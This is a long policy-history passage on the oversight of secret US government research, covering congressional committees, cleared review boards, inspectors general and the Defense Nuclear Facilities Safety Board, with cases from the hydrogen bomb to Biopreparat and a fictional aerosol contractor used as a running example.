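The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to supervise agencies in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for trouble themselves by reading reports, holding hearings and examining a sample of an agency's activities. In "fire alarm" oversight, legislators set up rules that help citizens and interest groups notice harm and complain, and they respond to those complaints.

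McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to searching for problems themselves ("police patrols"). Patrols take up time on activities that mostly bother no one, while an alarm leads to a problem that voters care about and lets the legislator take credit for fixing it. With alarms, other people also do most of the work of finding problems. A Congress that seems to neglect its duties may therefore be waiting for complaints.

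Secrecy prevents most outside complaints, because neighbours and rival firms cannot object to a project they have never heard of. Congress is left to rely on routine checks of its own, the kind of oversight legislators have the least reason to do. Section 119 is meant to force such checks by requiring annual reports to the committees whether or not anyone has complained, but it cannot make members read them.

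In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the weakness of the congressional intelligence committees comes largely from Congress's own choices. Few voters or interest groups reward a member for mastering intelligence, and members cannot publicise secret work. The House limits how long members can serve on its intelligence committee, so many leave soon after they have learned the subject. The Appropriations committees control the money, so an agency that displeases the intelligence committees can appeal to the appropriators instead.

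Zegart's argument applies only partly to SAPs. Members of the Armed Services committees often serve for many years, and bases and arms factories in their districts give them good reason to learn about defence. But these local interests mostly lead them to support more spending. A member whose district includes Larch's factory would have a strong motive to understand the contract but little reason to question it.

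### Total Information Awareness

Congress's best-known attempt to stop a defence research programme of this kind began when people raised the alarm, which they could do because the programme was public. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for DoD, set up an office to develop Total Information Awareness. The software would search records such as travel bookings, card payments and messages for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. It could just as easily have been used to monitor people who had done nothing wrong. The head of the office was John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been at the centre of the Iran-Contra scandal in the 1980s.

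DARPA had described the research openly, and newspapers began covering it in November 2002. Civil liberties groups on the left and right objected. Early in 2003 Congress adopted a proposal by Senator Ron Wyden that would cut off funding unless the administration explained the programme within 90 days. It also barred using the system on Americans without Congress's specific approval. DoD sent its explanation in May and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. In July senators drew attention to a related plan for an online market in which traders could bet on events such as terrorist attacks, and Poindexter resigned soon afterwards. That September Congress ended the programme's funding, and the office closed.

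However, the same law made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" used in foreign intelligence against terrorism, and a classified annex described these tools. Congress limited their use to military operations abroad and to foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. A few less controversial projects, including work on translation and detecting biological attacks, stayed at DARPA as public projects.

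Shane Harris reported in the *National Journal* article *TIA Lives On* (2006) that two of the most important parts of TIA had moved to a research office at National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters. One was the prototype that joined the separate tools into one system, which officials renamed Basketball. The other was Genoa II, software to help analysts and policymakers anticipate threats, which became Topsail. Research on protecting privacy, which Poindexter's office had also funded, apparently did not continue.

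At a public hearing in February 2006, Wyden asked whether projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence and the FBI director said they did not know. Michael Hayden, the deputy director of national intelligence, who had led the NSA at the time of the move, offered to answer in closed session.

Congress had approved the exception, so the agencies had not simply defied lawmakers. The members who wrote the classified annex presumably knew what it covered. They kept research they thought useful and set limits on it. But the part of the programme that closed was the public one, which outsiders could criticise, and the people who had raised the alarm could no longer tell whether anyone was observing those limits.

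### The power of the purse

Congress's control of money is the strongest power any outside body has over a SAP. The Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so a refusal to fund Larch's tests would end them. Congress can also release money in stages or make it depend on a report, as it did with Total Information Awareness. It can use this power without publicity, as when it ordered a review of Timber Wind before the newspapers had heard of it.

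A budget cut is a clumsy way to deal with a safety problem, though. A committee that learned about Larch's filters would probably want better filters, not untested masks. It could make funding conditional on the repair, but only if it knew about the fault, and DoD writes most of what the committee reads. Each committee has two staff members cleared for every ordinary SAP, so a programme that reports steady costs and no delays is unlikely to get much attention.

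Secrecy also makes it hard for members who do find a problem to win support. In December 2004 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate that the committee had voted two years running to end a secret programme he considered wasteful and dangerous to national security, but its funding had survived both times. Rockefeller could not name the programme or explain what was wrong with it, so most of his colleagues could not judge who was right. *The Washington Post* identified the programme as a stealth satellite.

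Congress also does much of its work on open programmes in private. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, six of the Senate Armed Services Committee's seven subcommittees met in closed session in June 2026 to consider their parts of the annual defence bill, as did the full committee. Voters could see that the committee approved the bill 18 to nine, but not what its members said about any programme.

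Congress has tried to enforce notification by restricting spending. U.S. Congress' *FY24 NDAA Conference Report* (2023) describes a ban on spending on unreported activities that have special access protection and involve unidentified anomalous phenomena, the official term for UFOs. The ban gives officials a reason to report, since an official who knowingly hides such an activity would also be spending money illegally. But a committee cannot easily enforce a ban on programmes it has never heard of, and its most likely source of information about them is the department that failed to report them.

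## Review boards with security clearances

The few congressional staff who can read about a secret programme are rarely toxicologists or reactor engineers. Governments can bring in such experts through a cleared review board, whose members hold security clearances and assess the safety, legality or ethics of secret research.

The agency responsible for the research usually sets up the board. It writes the board's instructions, picks the members, sponsors their clearances and decides which documents they need for their task. If the research is part of a special access programme, the agency must also add each member to the access list. Most boards can only advise, and they normally report to the officials who appointed them.

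### The hydrogen bomb

In 1946 Congress created a more independent board, the General Advisory Committee, to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb programme. The president, not the commission, appointed the committee's nine members. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, chaired the committee, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi were members.

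After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the commission's intelligence staff, so they knew nearly as much as anyone in government.

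The report by the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb project a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. It warned that only full tests could show whether a design worked, and that a working design would have no natural limit on its power. All eight members opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the bomb, which they said might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response. The same report called for more work on battlefield atomic bombs and urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material, so the committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

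The committee also asked the government to declassify enough about the bomb to explain the decision to the public. President Truman instead announced in January 1950 that work on it would continue. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, well within the committee's five years. The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in 1955, although the majority's six members had thought this far from certain to happen within a decade.

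The members had expertise, good access and a direct question to answer, but the president overruled them within about three months. The public could not read their report until the 1970s. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. The commissioners said they had based their decision on his character and associations, not his advice. But other advisers could see that an agency that disliked their advice might also control their clearances.

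### Secret experiments on people

During the Cold War, the Atomic Energy Commission conducted radiation experiments on people, many of whom had not consented. Reporting by Eileen Welsome of *The Albuquerque Tribune* turned the experiments into a national controversy in 1993. In January 1994, President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate them. The committee collected hundreds of thousands of pages of records and held public hearings, and its final report, published in October 1995, was 925 pages long, according to AIP.

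The committee accepted that the government might sometimes need to do classified research on people, but thought it should be rare. It wanted every subject to give informed consent and to know that the project was secret and which agency was paying for it. It also wanted an independent panel to approve each project. The panel's members would all hold clearances and be experts or citizens from outside government.

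Clinton responded in a memorandum of 27 March 1997, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997). He kept most of the advice but dropped the independent panel. Secret projects would instead go to an institutional review board, the kind of committee that already reviews most American research on people. The board would need only one member from outside government with a suitable clearance.

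A single outside member can always be outvoted, so the memorandum lets any board member appeal an approval. The appeal goes to the head of the agency and then to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The director can reject the project or refer the decision to a new board of cleared members, all from outside government.

These boards can block a project, which the General Advisory Committee could not. Under the Department of Energy's *Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2026), senior officials can reject a project that a board has approved, but they cannot approve one that the board has not. A board could stop the fictional Larch from testing army masks on volunteers in a classified experiment for that department, but it would have no say over tests on mannequins, even if the powder endangered the neighbours.

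The 1997 memorandum gave agencies a year to turn its terms into regulations. After that, agencies without such regulations could not do secret research on people. It also required the White House science office to publish the number of projects and subjects every year. It is unclear whether either happened across the government. According to the Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Develop Notice 443.1*, lawyers at the department, which inherited the commission's laboratories, did not settle until June 2015 that the memorandum was still in effect and applied to the department. The department had set up a central board for classified studies in 2012, according to ORISE's *Human Subjects Research*, but it did not issue detailed rules until its *Protection of Human Subjects in Classified Research* (2016).

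Some of the protections have since become weaker:

| | 1997 memorandum | 2016 notice | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiving informed consent | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed if the study fits a category that ordinary rules exempt |
| Approval after the board's vote | Head of the agency, in person | A senior department official, who may brief the Secretary first | Same as in 2016 |
| Last stage of appeal | White House science director | White House science director | White House science director or Director of National Intelligence |
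| Reporting | Yearly totals to Congress and the public | Yearly summary to the White House science office | Entries in a department database, updated every three years or after major changes |

The 2026 order still requires the full board to review every classified study, including those that no longer need consent. But the same senior official appoints every member of the department's central classified board, approves projects after the board's vote and hears the first appeal. Two of the department's programme managers co-chair the board, and the department's intelligence office supplies the vice chair. The cleared outsider is therefore the main external participant in a process that the department otherwise runs itself.

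The rules did produce some public information, though slowly. In 2018 the department released a list of its classified studies from the previous year under the Freedom of Information Act. The list gave names such as Idaho Bailiff and Moose Drool but little else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classified Human Subjects Research Continues at DOE* counted a dozen programmes. A website that collects government records asked for the next list in March 2019 and received a single page in January 2026. The Black Vault's *From Blue Dragon to Woodstock* (2026) reports that it showed 11 open projects, all rated as minimal risk, including one with 99 participants and others that analysed large sets of data. (The same article counts ten projects for the earlier year, not 12.)

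Other federal agencies sponsor almost all of the Department of Energy's classified human subject research and pay its full cost, according to a department memorandum quoted in *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy* (Aftergood, 2016). The board therefore reviews studies that bring money to the department's laboratories, often for sponsors that the public cannot identify.

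According to a summary in the University of Nevada, Reno's *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research*, DoD requires the board to have at least one voting member who is not a federal employee and lets dissenting members appeal to the Secretary of Defense. That appeal stays within the department, whereas the 1997 memorandum would have sent it to the White House. DoD last amended its instruction in July 2025, so the summary may be out of date.

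### Wartime fears of German germ weapons

Human research review boards assess whether a particular study is acceptable. In biodefence, scientists with security clearances have also had to judge what an enemy might do, and in the Second World War they were wrong about an important part of this.

In 1940 American health officials and the Army's Chemical Warfare Service thought that biological weapons would be useful mainly for sabotage. The Army's Surgeon General wanted better protection, and the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee to study them. Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, used the academy's archives to trace the committee's reasoning. In its report of February 1942, the committee, which lasted less than a year, called biological warfare "distinctly feasible" and argued that preparing a defence required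 studying offensive use.

The committee had little reliable intelligence about Germany or Japan. It therefore concentrated on what science made possible, and planners assumed that the enemy had already done whatever the Americans and British had thought of. According to one wartime estimate, it was "safe to assume" that the Germans had made much greater advances. Germany turned out to have no such programme. Japan did use biological weapons, but not the kind the Americans had prepared for. By the end of the war the United States had spent more than $44 million on a programme that was larger and far more sophisticated than either enemy's.

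Many of the scientists later became more cautious. In 1946 several members of the academy's committee wanted to close the programme or limit it to medical defence, but the Chemical Warfare Service wanted to expand it. In 1949 a new committee again suspected that the United States was behind its rival, but mainly recommended better medical and civil defences. A year later the military decided to build weapons. When President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969, the country had a stockpile of biological weapons and few usable medical defences against them.

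The cleared scientists thus had much more influence when they said that weapons were feasible than when they recommended restraint. The same was true of the General Advisory Committee. These are only a few cases, and officials had reasons of their own to fear the Soviet Union. But a board that can only advise may give a programme scientific authority at the start without being able to stop it later.

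In *Structuring Biodefense*, a dissertation on the same history, Okutani (2007) argues that secret military control produced weapons at the expense of medical defences. One wartime project supports this. It began as purely defensive work on a vaccine against a cattle disease, and within two years a plant was stockpiling the vaccine. Only afterwards did researchers consider using the disease as a weapon. The vaccine was the only successful one that the American programme developed and produced during the war.

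After 1969 the Army's medical biodefence institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland worked openly, although officials could still classify results that affected national security. In the 1980s its scientists published about 100 papers a year and tested treatments with colleagues abroad. This openness did not persuade the Soviet Union to do the same. It had begun to expand its secret biological weapons programme in 1973, a year after the two countries signed a treaty banning such weapons.

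### Bacchus, Clear Vision and Jefferson

By the late 1990s American agencies were again secretly studying how an enemy might attack with germs. The reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed three projects in *The New York Times* on 4 September 2001 and in their book *Germs*:

- In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a contractor build and test copies of a small Soviet germ bomb, because it feared that other countries might obtain the design.
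- In Bacchus, a DoD agency assembled a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment. It wanted to know whether terrorists could do the same without anyone noticing.
- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified microbe that Russian scientists had described, in order to check whether an American vaccine would still protect against it.

The government said all three were defensive and legal. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allows countries to keep biological agents in types and amounts they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. That covers Bacchus fairly well, because the plant made only harmless microbes. It probably covers Jefferson too, if the quantities were small and the vaccine test was the real purpose.

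Clear Vision is harder to defend. A separate clause of the treaty bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use biological agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and makes no exception for protective work. Critics argued that a copy of a germ bomb counts as a germ bomb regardless of its builders' intent. The government's supporters replied that the CIA had designed its copies for testing and had no hostile purpose. Clinton administration officials had disagreed about this among themselves, but outsiders could not join the argument until the newspaper published the story.

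The dispute is hard to settle because much of the treaty depends on intent, which foreign governments cannot see. A legal review by the agency's own lawyers does little to reassure them, since they cannot read it and have no reason to trust the lawyers. A few weeks before the article appeared, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty. Officials told the reporters that it did so partly to protect secret projects of this kind.

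All three projects had a plausible defensive purpose, and finding out whether a vaccine works is useful. The question was who should decide whether that benefit justified the danger and the suspicion, and in each case a small group of government officials made that decision.

### The reviews around the national biodefence centre

The September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed brought much more money to biodefence. The new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned a National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick to study which germs terrorists might use and where the country was vulnerable. A 2004 presentation listed work on producing, storing, modifying and spreading dangerous microbes, and officials originally meant to classify all of it. Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel responded with the article "Biodefense crossing the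 line". James Petro and Seth Carus later defended such research as a critical part of the country's defences.

The plans for secrecy became less sweeping, and by 2007 most of the centre's projects were unclassified. DHS classified some from the start because they drew on intelligence, and it could classify others if their results exposed a serious weakness. That March the policy specialist Gerald Epstein told Congress that secret work made up a much smaller part of American biodefence than many people suspected. But *Evaluating Classified Biodefense Research* (Aftergood, 2007) also quotes his prediction that the department's secret research would be among the most controversial parts of American biodefence.

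DHS responded to the criticism with several layers of review, which Okutani described as they stood in 2007. The most powerful was the Compliance Review Group, which the department created in 2005 to check its work against arms control treaties. The deputy secretary chaired the group, and its members included the general counsel and policy chief. A project needed an assessment before it received money, and another if it changed significantly or raised a concern.

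The project leader first wrote a summary and answered 22 questions about the work's purpose, materials and equipment. Analysts independent of the project then placed it in one of three categories. If they saw no concern, the group received a two- or three-paragraph summary. If outsiders might reasonably worry about the project, staff also briefed the group in person. The most sensitive projects required the members' signatures.

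A project like Larch's would have needed at least a briefing, because it involves spreading a toxin through the air. The group could also have stopped it, since the deputy secretary approved its findings on behalf of the department. If the members disagreed, the Secretary of Homeland Security decided. This made the group stronger than most advisory boards, but it was not an external check, because its members helped run the department that funded the research.

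The group also had little time for each project. By July 2007 it had met four times and reviewed hundreds of projects, an average of at least 50 per meeting. Most presumably fell into the lowest category, so the analysts who sorted them may have mattered more than the senior officials who met. The group could classify a project at any point, so its reviews could increase the amount of secret research, though they were meant to reassure people about it.

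The research contractor Battelle won the job of running the centre in December 2006 and created its own Scientific and Technical Advisory Council the next year. The council reviewed all the centre's work, partly to reassure the centre's scientists. Its members could say that a project worried them or might look bad to others, but they had no authority to recommend changes. Battelle did not announce their names, and anyone who wanted to publish them needed permission from the members' employers.

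The council may have caught mistakes, because a respected scientist's private doubts can carry weight. But the company that set it up, Battelle, earned money from the research and had built the copied bombs for Clear Vision. The public also had no way to judge whether the council's members were independent or what they had said.

The National Academy of Sciences examined the method Battelle had used for the government's first assessment of bioterrorism risks, but not the classified findings. DHS had to complete a security review before the public could see the academy's final report. In mid-2007, a presidential directive set up an interagency group that was supposed to be more independent than DHS's own reviewers. The government did not publish the directive, and little is known about the group's members or methods.

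Okutani praised the amount of internal scrutiny but found that it gave outsiders little idea of what the centre was doing, or why. This mattered because the risk assessment helped to decide which experiments came next. If officials assume that terrorists will try whatever is scientifically possible, their own laboratories may be the first to create a new danger. The wartime committee reasoned similarly about Germany. An outside critic might have asked for evidence that anyone else was pursuing the idea.

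Secrecy sometimes helped the centre protect the public. In one case, it found a threat to the water supply that a small change in official standards could address. The government made the change without explaining why, which removed the weakness without revealing it to potential attackers.

### The 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences

The United States Government's (2026) *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July, requires a single national body to review the most dangerous biological research for every federal agency that might fund it. No single body did this before. The policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent or toxin more harmful in ways that could do serious damage to society. An agency can fund a project that might fall under the ban only after the new body has reviewed it and made a recommendation.

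Before a project reaches the review body, the scientist in charge must decide whether the work might qualify and confirm the answer in writing. If it might, a committee at the scientist's institution helps assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency sends these documents to the review body, which should normally reply within 90 days.

This process relies heavily on scientists to report their own work, although the funding agency must also look for cases they have missed. Each year the body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work does not qualify. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years over false statements.

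The policy calls the body an "independent third-party review body", but the agencies that fund the research set it up. Its members are officials and experts in fields including medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security. They must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and the body must provide their names, which is an improvement on Battelle's council. The body makes a "final recommendation", but the funding agency decides. The policy does not cover what happens if the agency rejects the advice.

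The funding agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the body. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, said in July that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until its own rules were ready. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that the government will lift the wider suspension only once agencies have issued their guidance and the new review system exists. In the meantime, the pause restrained this research more than the body's advice could.

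Agency heads can request a faster review, lasting 30 days or less, if the work responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is "critical to national security". They must first consult the White House science director and the president's national security adviser. The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research still applies. An agency may use the faster review only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks, so the agency that wants the work must judge the main question before the reviewers do. The policy does not define "critical to national security", and a defence agency could plausibly apply the phrase to much of its biological research.

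The body must publish a report each year on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise national security, laboratory security, business secrets or personal information. Some of these omissions are sensible, but the policy does not require the body to say how many recommendations it has left out. The 1997 memorandum on human research was better on this point, at least as written, because it required a public count even when every detail of a project was secret. Funding agencies must also report each year to three White House offices, but the policy requires no report to Congress.

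The policy does not mention classified research or require members of the review body to hold security clearances. On its face it covers secret work, because it applies to every federal agency that funds research with biological agents and to contractor-run government laboratories, with no exception for defence. It also directs the body to let defence and intelligence agencies share information and draw on their existing reviews of biological research. It does not set out how the body would examine a proposal that some or all of its members were not allowed to read.

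Suppose DoD asked Larch to make its toxin powder spread more easily, so that the mask tests would be more demanding. That could count as potential gain-of-function research, because the policy covers toxins and attempts to make them easier to spread. DoD would have to send the proposal to the review body, but if the work were a SAP, DoD would also decide which of the body's members could see it. It could clear several members, rely on its own internal review or give the body a summary without the classified facts. The policy does not specify which of these would be enough. Agencies could specify this in their own guidance, which the White House must approve.

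## Inspectors at secret sites

A review board mostly judges what a programme's own staff have written down. An inspectorate is a standing body with a right to enter sites, read records and report its findings, so it can check whether the written account is true. If a board read that the test chamber at Larch Aerosols had suitable filters, for example, an inspector could open the chamber and look at them.

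Secrecy makes inspection harder because the people being inspected usually control site access, files and security clearances. They may also have good reasons to refuse full access, since an inspector who sees everything may learn secrets unrelated to the inspection.

### The Department of Defense Inspector General

The president nominates the Inspector General of the Department of Defense (DoD), and the Senate confirms the choice. The inspector general can start an audit without waiting for a complaint, read the department's records and subpoena documents from contractors. These powers extend to special access programs (SAPs), and the office used them to audit one called Timber Wind. A 2010 DoD directive required the office to keep a dedicated staff trained to examine SAPs.

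The Secretary of Defense can block many of these inquiries. The law (published on govinfo) lets the Secretary stop the inspector general from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, seeing certain information or issuing a subpoena. This power applies only when the inquiry requires information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations elsewhere in DoD, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The last category could cover most special access programs, because officials create them to protect information they consider especially at risk.

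The inspector general must report any use of this power to committees of Congress within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General*. The Secretary then has another 30 days to give the committees reasons. A Secretary therefore cannot lawfully block an inquiry without Congress hearing about it, although the committees still won't know what the inquiry would have found. Other agencies have similar rules. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) recounts that Congress asked for a list of agencies with similar powers after a former inspector general testified that the Treasury Secretary could block investigations.

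A president can also remove an inspector general. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17, including Robert Storch at DoD. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and only two cabinet departments kept their inspectors general, according to TribLive. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. Storch and others sued, arguing that Trump had given neither. The government's lawyers replied that the president can remove inspectors general without cause and without waiting 30 days.

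Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law in firing the inspectors general, but she did not reinstate them (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*, 2025). Reinstatement required them to show irreparable harm, and Reyes held that being unable to work for 30 days did not qualify (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). Had she reinstated them, Trump could have given proper notice and removed them again a month later.

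The ruling leaves the notice rule in force but hard to enforce. The Department of Defense's auditors kept working under an acting head, so the dismissal did not end inspections of secret programmes. But any later inspector general will know that the job has little protection, which may affect which programmes the office chooses to examine.

The inspector general's office is at best a partly external check. It does not run or buy secret programmes, but it belongs to the department that does, and the inspector general works under the Secretary's general supervision.

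### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress went further with nuclear weapons sites. In 1988 it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an inspectorate outside the Department of Energy, which owns the sites. For most of the Cold War, the department and its predecessors had policed the safety of their own weapons plants. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes how the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, along with the waning of the Cold War, made legislators doubt that self-policing was enough.

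The Board oversees about 100 facilities at ten active sites, where contractors do most of the work. At the Pantex plant in Texas, for example, workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The Board has about 110 staff, nearly two-thirds of them in technical posts. Resident inspectors work at five of the sites and report each week on what they see. The 14 residents produced 249 reports in fiscal 2025, according to the DNFSB (2026), and anyone can read them online.

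The law that created the Board largely reverses the need-to-know rule. The Secretary of Energy must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information the Board considers necessary, but may still turn away anyone who lacks the right clearance or whose duties do not require the access.

The Board cannot write regulations, fine a contractor or shut down a plant. Its strongest tool is a formal recommendation to the Secretary. The Board must publish the recommendation for comment, and the Secretary must answer it in writing. A Secretary who accepts a recommendation must draw up a plan and carry it out within a year, or explain the delay to Congress. The Library of Congress' *DNFSB*, an official history of the Board's first 20 years, describes how it used these tools to exert authority that was "effectively action-forcing".

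The early record supports this. The Board issued 13 recommendations in 1990 and 1991, and the Department of Energy (1992) accepted them all. By 2007 the Board had issued 49, of which 36 were closed, meaning that the department had finished the promised work and resolved the safety issue (Department of Energy's *About Board Recommendations*). The Board averaged nearly three recommendations a year over that period, but has issued only four since the start of 2019.

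| Recommendation | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-1 | Accident hazards at Pantex | Accepted, and closed in January 2025 |
| 2019-2 | Radioactive tritium at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina | Rejected in full |
| 2020-1 | The department's nuclear safety rules | Accepted, but several promised documents are overdue |
| 2023-1 | Moving radioactive material within a site | Accepted, with work continuing in late 2025 |

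The Department of Energy (2020) rejected the tritium recommendation because it thought work already under way dealt with the Board's concerns. The Board could only keep asking about progress, and in 2023 it requested annual reports. The Department of Energy (2024) accepted the most recent recommendation, which came from a review of Los Alamos. The laboratory had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle carrying radioactive material going off a cliff.

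The Board also raises problems in letters, so the lower number of recommendations does not necessarily mean that the sites have become safer. In fiscal 2024 it sent 20 letters with technical reports attached, half of which required an answer. Reviews in 2018 found that divisions among the Board's members had made it less effective.

### The 2018 order and the response from Congress

In May 2018 the Department of Energy replaced the manual that governed its dealings with the Board. The two agencies had developed the first version together in 1996, but the department wrote the replacement, Order 140.1, largely by itself. It argued that the old manual had blurred the line between the department, which owns the plants and regulates their safety, and its outside advisers.

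The Board's chairman objected that the order kept information from the Board and claimed to exempt on-site workers from the Board's oversight. The Board held public hearings on the order in August and November. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) later found that the order contained restrictions that were not in the law and conflicted with a long-standing practice of letting Board staff attend certain meetings at Pantex.

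The Board had no power to overturn the order, but Congress did, and it amended the law in December 2019, 19 months after the order appeared. The amendment made clear that the Board's mission includes protecting workers, narrowed the Secretary's grounds for refusing access, and confirmed that the Board may see the department's internal deliberations, provided that it does not publish them. The department issued a revised order in June 2020 and signed an agreement on access with the Board in February 2022.

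### Refused access in 2026

The dispute resumed on 10 March 2026, when two senior Department of Energy officials told the managers of the weapons sites in a memorandum not to give the Board draft safety standards or information about internal deliberations. If the managers thought a request might fall outside the Board's authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters.

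The department argues that the Board only gives advice, that its authority covers only defence nuclear facilities and the standards currently in force, and that the Secretary must protect the executive branch's private deliberations. The memorandum also cites a sentence in the law that excludes "the safety of atomic weapons" from the Board's functions. In an April letter to the Secretary, the DNFSB (2026) pointed out that the next sentence entitles the Board to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work. It added that Congress had settled the question of internal deliberations in 2019.

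The Board has the better argument on both points. The department is right that some buildings at weapons sites lie outside the Board's remit, but that doesn't mean local managers should decide what the Board needs to see. If they can withhold anything they think might be irrelevant, the Board must first persuade the people it is inspecting that what it wants to see is relevant.

In a July report to Congress, the DNFSB (2026) listed eight outright refusals in six months and called its problems with access the most significant in its history. At Pantex, the Board's staff wanted to examine the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, because stray electrical energy could be very dangerous there. On 11 March the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that makes and maintains the weapons, suspended its help while it considered whether the Board had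 jurisdiction. It had not answered by July.

An underground laboratory in Nevada shows why delay can matter as much as refusal. The laboratory is for experiments with nuclear material that stop short of a chain reaction. Board staff spent five months trying to discuss plans to exempt it from certain fire and life-safety requirements. In January the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the weapons agency's leaders had conditionally approved the exemption in the meantime, although the agency's own expert analysis had found it technically unjustifiable. A November article in the local press, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), reported the Board's complaint that it could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work or access to databases at the Nevada site.

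In its annual report, the Department of Energy (2026) says it gave the Board more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests in fiscal 2025. That is a lot of cooperation, but the fiscal year ended in September 2025, before most of the refusals.

The Board also has almost no members. It should have five, and last did in 2017. The chair's departure in January 2025 left two members, one short of a quorum, according to DNFSB OIG (2025), a report by the Board's inspector general. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027. Lee was still the only member in July 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026).

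Without a quorum, the Board cannot issue recommendations or hold hearings, both of which it did in 2018. The 2019 law that protected its access also barred members from staying past the end of their terms, except to preserve a quorum. By October 2025 the Board had no quorum, so the exception did not apply and Summers had to leave. Some Department of Energy officials have since argued that they do not have to answer certain requests while the Board lacks a quorum, which the Board disputes.

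The Board's technical staff have kept working. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) mentions a continuing review of the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. On 28 October 2026, highly radioactive material caught fire inside a sealed safety box at a Savannah River laboratory and burned for 45 minutes. The Board soon made the details public in a one-page report, according to La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*. The extinguisher had failed to put out the fire and sprayed chemicals into the room, injuring a worker. Laboratory staff had been processing far larger quantities than before, and some emergency crews could not get through security because their badges lacked the right markings. Tests found no contamination, and the weapons agency said that the public had never been at risk.

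The inspectors' report came too late to prevent this fire, but staff at other sites can learn from it. The report also shows that an inspectorate can keep the public informed about a weapons site even after losing much of its influence over the department.

### Biopreparat

American inspectorates can ask Congress for help when an agency denies them access, but international inspectors can only go where a government has agreed to let them in. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for any inspectors. Cross (2021) explains that American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections, and quotes the American negotiator calling the treaty a "gentleman's agreement".

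Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, which was officially part of the civilian microbiology industry. Biopreparat made vaccines and other medical products, which gave it a legitimate reason to employ microbiologists and run large fermenters, but its institutes also secretly developed germs as weapons for the army. South Africa's front companies used a similar disguise, but Biopreparat was much bigger, with tens of thousands of employees at dozens of sites.

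Western governments had suspicions but little proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. Reliable information about Biopreparat came only when insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main research institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992. CISSM (2013), a presentation on the Soviet programme, gives their posts.

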